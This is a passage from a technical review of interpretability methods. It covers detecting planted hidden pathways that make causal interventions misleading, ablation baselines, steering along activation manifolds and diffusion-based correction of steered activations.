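The scores of 0.82 to 1.00 for visible pathways are less impressive than they look. In the silent family, clamping sets the planted units to zero, which is almost the same operation that produced the labels. The hijack and distributed families are a somewhat fairer test, because there HPC has to detect ordinary neurons at unusual values. A stricter version that clamps only neurons that are almost never active on natural prompts scored 0.51 to 0.77 on these two families. Liu and Chen describe all three visible families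 as sanity checks.

The averages also give a configuration with five wrong-mechanism successes as much weight as one with hundreds. When Liu and Chen converted the scores to ranks within each configuration and pooled them, HPC's scores for visible pathways in GPT-2 on pronouns fell to between 0.68 and 0.77. Part of the fall comes from comparing ranks across configurations with very different proportions of wrong-mechanism successes, so the pooled scores may be too low.

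In the more informative in-range results, HPC scored between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. Projection raised the scores to between 0.73 and 0.85 on both Pythia models and on Qwen's agreement task, but the score on Qwen's pronoun task stayed at 0.48. That 0.48 is uncertain because only 6 of the pronoun task's 24 configurations had enough wrong-mechanism successes to score, but no detector did reliably better than chance on that task.

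### What training an intervention finds

A method that searches for an effective edit may find a hidden pathway more often than a fixed edit. To test this, Liu and Chen trained DAS on models that already contained planted pathways. When the pathways were visible, 81% to 100% of DAS's successes on the pronoun task were pathway-dominated. The DAS objective does not distinguish a planted unit from the model's own computation.

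On agreement, the share of pathway-dominated interventions was 0.2% to 7% for GPT-2 but 47% to 76% for Qwen. Liu and Chen attribute GPT-2's low share to a strong natural signal for number, which DAS could use as easily as the planted pathway. The shares must also depend on how strong Liu and Chen made the pathways. The percentages aren't rates of false success, because some pathway-dominated interventions would have succeeded anyway.

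In another test, they prevented DAS from using the direction it had found in the unmodified model and the 32 directions along which natural activations vary most. This put most of the genuine signal out of reach, so DAS should have failed, but it still succeeded on 8% to 26% of pronoun examples when the pathways were visible. Between 76% and 100% of those successes were pathway-dominated. This reproduces the phenomenon Makelov and colleagues described, in a setting where researchers can confirm the cause by switching off the pathway.

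*A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) uses DAS to study how models choose pronouns, and takes high interchange intervention accuracy to mean that "the causal hypothesis is faithfully implemented". The experiments with planted pathways show that high accuracy alone can't establish this, though they don't show that the paper's conclusions are wrong.

For GPT-2, Liu and Chen also added a penalty to DAS for unnatural activity in later layers. On pronouns with visible pathways, this cut the pathway-dominated share of successes from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. With the penalty, the restricted version of DAS succeeded less often, but at least 92% of its remaining successes were still pathway-dominated. So the penalty helped mainly when DAS had a natural mechanism to use instead of the pathway.

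Selecting explanations by their score under intervention can also mislead when no pathways have been planted. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied circuits, subsets of a network's connections that supposedly produce one behaviour. Researchers usually score a circuit by replacing the signals outside it and checking how closely the output matches that of the full model. Geng and colleagues compared pairs of equal-sized circuits found in language models by four search methods. In 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit that scored better reproduced fewer of the model's answers on new prompts.

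They then restored some of the original signals in 100 selected cases, and the preference reversed in 96. This supports their view that the replaced signals helped cause the wrong choices, but because the cases were selected, the result doesn't measure how often this happens. Their test of answers also replaces the signals outside the circuit with activations from other prompts, so it measures behaviour in a different artificial condition. The usual score compares whole probability distributions, while the test counts matching answers, so some disagreement between them is expected.

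### Looking for hidden pathways in unmodified models

Liu and Chen also applied HPC to the original models, adding indirect object identification (the task with Mary and John) as a third task. They flagged a success if its HPC was above 1, which means clamping removed more than a typical natural margin. For full patches, mean-difference patches and ordinary DAS, they flagged at most 0.8% of successes in any model and task.

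Restricted DAS gave mixed results. In Pythia-6.9B, Liu and Chen excluded only the direction of greatest natural variation and the one ordinary DAS had found. Restricted DAS then succeeded on 24% to 33% of examples, depending on the task, and HPC flagged none of the 2,232 successes. Liu and Chen think the genuine signal probably extends beyond the excluded directions. This agrees with the reply by Wu and colleagues, who had expected representations to be spread out.

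In Qwen2.5-7B, the same test on agreement flagged 49 of 154 successes, or about 32%. Excluding the top four directions instead of one gave almost the same result, 47 of 155, but the two results are hardly independent because both tests used the same sites and random seeds. With 32 directions excluded, the test flagged only 2 of 55 successes. On pronouns, it flagged 12% to 14% of successes with one or four directions excluded, and on indirect object identification it flagged none.

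All the flagged successes with one or four directions excluded came from edits at the last token. They involved neurons that are active on natural prompts but had gone outside their usual range, not dormant units. Liu and Chen call these cases candidates because there is no planted pathway to switch off to confirm the diagnosis. Clamping one layer may also cause later layers to compensate, making the clamped activity look more important than it was.

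The low rates elsewhere are evidence only against the use of visible pathways. Liu and Chen checked this by applying the same threshold to successes known to use the wrong mechanism. It caught 80% to 94% of those that used visible pathways, but at most 2.6% of those that used in-range ones. In Pythia-6.9B, it caught one of 1,182 in-range cases. At that rate, if all 2,232 successes of restricted DAS had depended on in-range pathways, the test would have flagged about two of them. Finding none is therefore very little evidence that restricted DAS avoided unnatural combinations of normal values.

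This also does not settle the dispute between Makelov and colleagues and Wu and colleagues about how common misleading directions are. Liu and Chen edited only the residual stream, and both sides would predict low rates there because Makelov and colleagues also expected fewer misleading directions in it.

Even without a planted pathway, a successful edit can be far from natural. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, examined steering, which adds a vector to an activation to push the output towards a chosen answer. In one setting with a Qwen model and one with a Llama model, copying the natural activation for the target answer into a single layer had less than 2% of the effect of patching all the remaining layers. Steering vectors achieved 54% and 82% of that effect, but they were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical natural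 change. Vectors of natural length had little effect. Steering therefore evidently did not work by recreating the activation that the model normally has at that layer.

### Templates, coverage and repeatability

In the benchmark, "natural" means typical of the template prompts. Liu and Chen used prompts like the one about the king from Paris to set each pathway's threshold, and estimated each neuron's range from the same prompts. They did not check whether ordinary web text would switch on a supposedly silent unit or bring a flagged neuron in Qwen to similar values. A broader sample would probably give wider ranges, so HPC would flag fewer interventions. But with very wide ranges, HPC could miss a neuron value that is normal in Python code but abnormal in a sentence about a king. Liu and Chen acknowledge that separate natural text would be a stricter reference.

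HPC also clamps only MLP neurons at the last token, so it could miss a hidden pathway that runs through attention or another position. For the two largest models, Liu and Chen examined only every second one of the later MLP layers (always including the one with the planted units), so their check of the unmodified versions of those models was less thorough.

The pathways were planted by hand at a chosen strength, so the benchmark can't show how often training creates pathways like these. The tasks are also narrow. The agreement task used 47 noun pairs, the pronoun task used 20, and both have only two possible answers. Applying HPC to open-ended text would require a different definition of natural runs "with the same output".

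The main pattern was stable across three random seeds in the larger models, but individual results can vary a lot. When Liu and Chen reran one GPT-2 configuration with the same code and seed on a different graphics processor, wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 of 1,024 to 66 of 853. HPC's AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.76, and the AUROC of Grant and colleagues' algorithm fell from 0.72 to 0.51. Local-PCA distance stayed well below chance both times, at 0.32 and 0.26. The work is a preprint, and nobody outside the team has published a replication.

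## Keeping changed activations close to natural ones

Clamping later neurons can expose some misleading interventions after a researcher has made them. Other methods try to prevent them by inserting activations that the network could plausibly have produced itself. The choice of inserted activation matters even for ablation, the simplest kind of intervention. A researcher ablates a component by overwriting its activation with a value that contains no information about the current text, then measures how much the output changes.

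### What to put in place of an ablated activation

Researchers have several options:

- Zero ablation sets the activation to zero.
- Mean ablation sets it to its average over a dataset.
- Resample ablation copies it from a run on another text. Causal scrubbing, a method from Redwood Research for testing a hypothesis about a network, does this with texts that the hypothesis treats as equivalent.
- Optimal ablation sets it to the constant that changes the output least on average. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, proposed this method.

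Suppose a component's activation is −1 on half of all texts and +1 on the other half. Its mean is 0, so zero ablation and mean ablation both set it to a value it never produces, which puts the network into an unnatural state. The counterfactual latent loss can fail in the same way because it pulls patched activations towards an average of natural ones.

Suppose one network outputs $a^2$ and another outputs $ab$, where $b$ is a separate component. On every natural text, $b$ equals $a$ and both networks output 1. The table gives the average squared error after ablating $a$.

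| Output | Zero or mean ablation | Resample ablation | Optimal ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a^2$ | 1 | 0 | 0, with $a=1$ or $a=-1$ |
| $ab$ | 1 | 2 | 1, with $a=0$ |

In the first network, zero and mean ablation make the component look important, although its value never affects the output on natural text. In the second, a resampled $a$ has a natural value but disagrees with $b$ half the time. This unnatural combination turns the output into −1. The best constant for the second network is 0, so the least damaging replacement can be a value that the component never produces.

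Li and Janson distinguish two kinds of damage. Deletion removes information that later layers need. Spoofing inserts false information, so that the model treats the text like a different one, or in a way it never treated any training text. They want to measure deletion alone. Let $g(a)$ be the average loss when the component has the constant value $a$, measured against the full model's own predictions. If a method draws its replacement $A$ independently of the text, its loss satisfies

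$$\mathbb{E}[g(A)]\ \ge\ \min_a g(a)$$

because an average can't be lower than the minimum. Zero, mean and resample ablation therefore never beat the optimal constant. Any extra loss they cause must come from spoofing, since the constant contains no information about the text either.

Li and Janson acknowledge that the optimal constant can still spoof. In the second network, the right answer is always 1, so there is no information to lose, yet the error is 1.

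They compared the methods on indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. For the median attention head or MLP, optimal ablation caused 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as resample ablation. Resampling thus seems to have done more damage than mean ablation even though it inserts natural values, as the second toy network would lead one to expect.

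Optimal ablation's ranking of the components was also the closest to that of a method designed for this task, which copies in the activation from the same sentence with different names. The rank correlation was 0.907, compared with about 0.83 for mean and resample ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation. This is encouraging, but it covers one narrow task, and gradient descent has to find a new constant for every component and task. Like DAS, the search also minimizes loss regardless of how the model achieves it, so the constant could activate a hidden pathway.

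### Steering in a straight line

Steering replaces an activation $h$ with

$$h'=h+\alpha v$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the strength, and the steering vector $v$ is often the difference between two class averages, as in mean-difference patching. Increasing $\alpha$ moves the activation along a straight line, so the activation may leave the set of natural activations if that set is curved.

For example, suppose the activations for the seven weekdays lie evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1. The midpoint of the straight line between two days that are an angle $\theta$ apart is $\cos(\theta/2)$ from the centre. For Monday and Tuesday this distance is 0.90, so the line stays close to the circle. For Monday and Thursday it is 0.22, so the midpoint is far from every weekday. A path around the circle also ends at Thursday, but it passes through Tuesday and Wednesday on the way.

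### A car that jumps between positions

*The World Inside Neural Networks*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, illustrates the problem using mountain car, a simulated task in which a car has to build up momentum to climb out of a valley. Goodfire trained a small network to predict the next video frame from the previous frame and an action, such as accelerating left or right.

The network in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) first encodes each frame as 64 numbers. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues collected these activations from 100 runs, grouped them by the car's position, averaged each group and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They then moved the activation from one position to another in 20 steps, either along the curve or in a straight line.

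Along the curve, the predicted frames showed the car moving smoothly up the hill, but along the straight line, the car blurred or its position became ambiguous before it suddenly appeared at the destination. Goodfire describes large "voids" between natural activations where the output is garbled. Some straight paths also cross the curve at an unrelated position, and the car jumps there. This can happen because the curve folds back on itself, and frames from the left wall and the goal have similar activations even though the two places are far apart.

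The frames are good evidence, because the network itself produced them from the edited activations. The accompanying statistics are weaker. Wurgaft and colleagues report a correlation of 0.99 between distances along the activation curve and distances along a curve of outputs, but only 0.06 when they used straight-line distances between activations. However, these "outputs" are probabilities over positions that they calculated from the activations:

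$$p_b\propto e^{-\|v-\mu_b\|/\tau}$$

where $v$ is the activation, $\mu_b$ is the average for position group $b$, and $\tau$ is a constant. Both curves therefore describe the same activations, so a high correlation says little about the predicted frames.

### Changing an average without changing the spread

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, also from Goodfire, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave the language model Llama-3.2-1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched that distribution. They call the activation behind such a prediction a belief state, and the curved set of these activations a belief manifold.

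To find the curve, they averaged the activations for lists with each mean from 300 to 700 in steps of 50, all with a standard deviation of 100, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. The task was to start with activations for a mean of 300 and make the model predict numbers around 500, still with a standard deviation of 100. Straight steering added half the difference between the averages for 700 and 300 to the activations, while the alternative moved them along the curve.

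Steering in a straight line moved the mean to 500 but made the predictions much more spread out. Steering along the curve kept the standard deviation close to 100. The paper shows this gain in plots but doesn't give a single number for it.

Curvature may not be the full explanation. They steered at the last layer, where only a normalisation step and one matrix separate the activation from the token scores. If we ignore the normalisation, the halfway activation gives each number $k$ the average of its two scores. For two exact normal distributions with standard deviation $\sigma$, this average is

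$$\frac12\left[-\frac{(k-300)^2}{2\sigma^2}-\frac{(k-700)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right]=-\frac{(k-500)^2}{2\sigma^2}+\text{constant}$$

which is exactly the intended distribution. The extra spread must therefore come from the normalisation or from inaccuracies in the model's predictions. The tails are a likely source, since a list centred on 300 should make 700 about 3,000 times less probable than 300, and the model may not be that precise. Following the curve still helps, because it passes through averages of real activations whatever caused its shape.

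Sarfati and colleagues also steered with linear probes. Steering in a single direction, from the probe for 300 to the probe for 700, again increased the spread. Gradually changing the direction along a series of probes kept the spread stable, but only between about 300 and 500. They could not reconstruct the activations for other combinations of mean and standard deviation by adding a curve for the mean to a curve for the standard deviation, so steering at a different spread would probably require collecting new activations.

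### Weekdays, months, letters and ages

Wurgaft and colleagues repeated the comparison on Llama-3.1-8B with questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" They averaged the activations for each answer and fitted one curve through these averages and another through the average output probabilities. Their score adds up how far the outputs stray from the second curve during steering, using the distance

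$$d(p,q)=-\log\sum_i\sqrt{p_i q_i}$$

which is zero when $p$ and $q$ are identical.

| Task | Straight steering | Steering along the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

The curved paths scored 2.8 times better on average. On straight paths, probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* includes an example where the model starts to predict tokens that aren't weekdays.

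The ratio is easier to interpret than the scores because it is the same whether the scores are averages or sums over the path. The paper's formula defines the score as an average, but an average distance of 5.21 would mean an overlap of only about 0.5% with natural outputs, even on the curved path. If the score were instead a sum over the path's 50 points, the typical overlap would be about 90%, which fits the paper's description much better.

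The curve is also partly interpolated. No question has an answer halfway between Monday and Tuesday, so the activations form seven clusters, and the curve passes through the gaps between them, just as the mean of clusters at −1 and +1 fell in the gap between those. The gaps are shorter than on a straight line from Monday to Thursday, but the model may never produce the activations in them.

A test in the opposite direction gives some independent support. Wurgaft and colleagues searched for activations that would make the outputs follow the output curve, without requiring the activations to follow the activation curve. For weekdays, the resulting paths matched the activation curve with an $R^2$ of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. For ages, the values were only 0.47 and 0.24. They searched only along the directions in which natural activations vary most, which probably improved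 the match.

All these concepts have a known order and appear directly in the next token. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that traits such as sycophancy may not have a comparable curve.

### Behaviours and tone of voice

Raval, Song and colleagues, none of whom works at Goodfire, tested less orderly concepts in *Curveball Steering* (2026). Their method describes each activation by combinations of its coordinates, such as squares and products, and keeps the main directions of variation. It takes a straight step in this new space, then approximately converts the result back, which gives a curved path in the original space. Finally, it adds back the part of the original activation that the conversion lost.

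They compared this with ordinary mean-difference steering on two small models. For behaviours, the table shows the percentage-point change in the probability of choosing an answer that matches the behaviour. For tone, it shows the change in a score out of 100 given by another language model. "Corrigible" means willing to accept correction.

| Target | Phi-3.5-mini, straight | Phi-3.5-mini, curved | Llama-3.2-1B, straight | Llama-3.2-1B, curved |
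|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigible | 2.1 | 93.4 | 21 | 17 |
| Power-seeking | 2.9 | 14.9 | 16 | 47 |
| Self-aware | 0.6 | 25.4 | 14 | 24 |
| Wealth-seeking | 2.3 | 6.7 | 15 | 28 |
| Excited | 90 | 90 | 41.4 | 37.9 |
| Humorous | 85 | 75 | 54.9 | 28.2 |
| Rude | 61 | 100 | 85.7 | 26.1 |
| Sad | 85 | 100 | 15.4 | 19.5 |

Curved steering had the larger effect in seven of the eight comparisons on behaviours. On tone, it did better in three comparisons, worse in four and tied in one, so the abstract's claim that it "consistently outperforms" straight steering is too strong.

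The comparison also measures the size of the effect, which is different from closeness to natural activations. The two methods take steps in different spaces, so the same nominal strength can change the activation by very different amounts. Straight steering hardly affected Phi's answers about behaviour but strongly affected its tone, so the strengths tried for behaviour may have been too low. Curved steering also takes more computation per token. Raval and colleagues tested no model above 4 billion parameters.

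Straight steering may also fail for reasons other than a curved set of activations. In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) studied how sharply a model's behaviour responds to small changes in the steering vector. They found a few very sensitive directions, and steering along these reversed the intended behaviour in 53% to 100% of cases, depending on the setting. Removing these directions from the steering vector reduced the curvature of the response along it by a median factor of 4, while typically shortening the vector by less than 3%. The shortened vector presumably leaves the activation about as far from natural ones as before, so distance alone is unlikely to explain the sensitivity.

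### Correcting activations with a diffusion model

Fitting a curve requires researchers to know the concept and its possible values. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, instead trained a general model of natural activations. It is a diffusion model, a network that learns to turn random noise into samples resembling its training data. They trained it on one billion activations from the middle layer of a Llama model as it processed web text.

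During training, they mix each natural activation $z_0$ with random noise $\epsilon$,

$$z_t=(1-t)z_0+t\epsilon$$

and the diffusion model learns to predict $\epsilon-z_0$, the direction from the activation to the noise. To correct a steered activation, they mix it with an equal weight of noise ($t=0.5$) and let the diffusion model remove the noise in 20 steps. This should restore natural details while keeping most of the change that steering made.

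For the component with values of −1 and +1, a perfect diffusion model moves positive noisy values to +1 and negative ones to −1. A steered value of 3 becomes $1.5+0.5\epsilon$ after mixing with noise and ends at +1 about 99.9% of the time. A value of 0 is equally likely to end at −1 or +1. But a natural +1 becomes $0.5+0.5\epsilon$, which is negative 16% of the time, and the model then moves it to −1 even though it needed no correction. Adding less noise would reduce these mistakes but also weaken the correction. Real activations have thousands of coordinates, which should make such large errors rarer.

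Noising and denoising natural activations from Llama-8B raised the language model's loss by 0.051, compared with 0.198 for replacing those activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions. The correction therefore does some damage, but less than the reconstructions do.

Luo and colleagues applied the correction to steering with sparse autoencoder features, persona vectors (directions for traits such as "evil") and vectors for positive sentiment. A language model used as a grader generally gave corrected outputs higher scores for the intended concept than uncorrected outputs of equal fluency. The correction helped most when the steering vector was at least as long as a typical activation. Strong steering could still harm fluency, however. In their examples of an "evil" persona, the corrected and uncorrected outputs both scored only 34 out of 100 for fluency.

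Training the diffusion model took up to 5.6 days on one A100 processor. Using it may take more computation than training it, because the version for Llama-8B has 3.4 billion parameters and runs 20 times per correction. Correcting every generated token takes roughly eight times as much arithmetic as running the language model itself. Halving the gap between the diffusion model's loss and its estimated minimum takes about 60 times as much training computation.

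Generated activations also differ from natural ones. Luo and colleagues measured the difference using the Fréchet distance, which compares the means and covariances of two samples. For Llama-8B, the distance between generated and natural activations was 5.93, compared with 2.60 between two natural samples. Even a distance of zero would not show that the two distributions match. A normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 has the same mean and variance as the clusters at −1 and +1, so the Fréchet distance between them is zero, although most values from the normal distribution lie well away from both clusters.

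### When unnatural activations are worth studying

Steering can be useful even when it produces unnatural activations, as the very long vectors in the study by Shih and colleagues did. Goodfire also accepts that straight vectors work well where the concept follows a straight line. A developer who wants a model to write more cheerfully can judge the result by reading it. For uses like this, distance from natural activations matters only if it damages the text or causes side effects. It matters more when researchers use steering to explain how the model normally produces cheerful text.

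A learned standard of what is natural can also hide real behaviour. If the diffusion model was trained on few examples of some rare kind of text, it may move a genuine activation from that text towards more common ones. Luo and colleagues' model also treats each token's activation separately, so it can't detect when a corrected activation doesn't fit the rest of the passage or, like Liu and Chen's planted pathways, has unnatural effects in later layers.

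Keeping every edit natural would also prevent researchers from learning how the network behaves on unnatural activations, which was Olah's main concern. In the network that outputs $a^2$, every natural edit gives 1, so researchers need an unnatural edit to discover that $a=0$ gives 0. Goodfire also found the garbled frames only by moving activations off the curve.

Adding an arbitrary vector to a model's activations may create a state that no text can produce, not even an unfamiliar one. The model's behavior in such a state is weak evidence of how it will respond to strange prompts. Running the model on strange prompts tests this more directly. But a developer who plans to steer a deployed model also needs to study unnatural activations, because steering will produce them.
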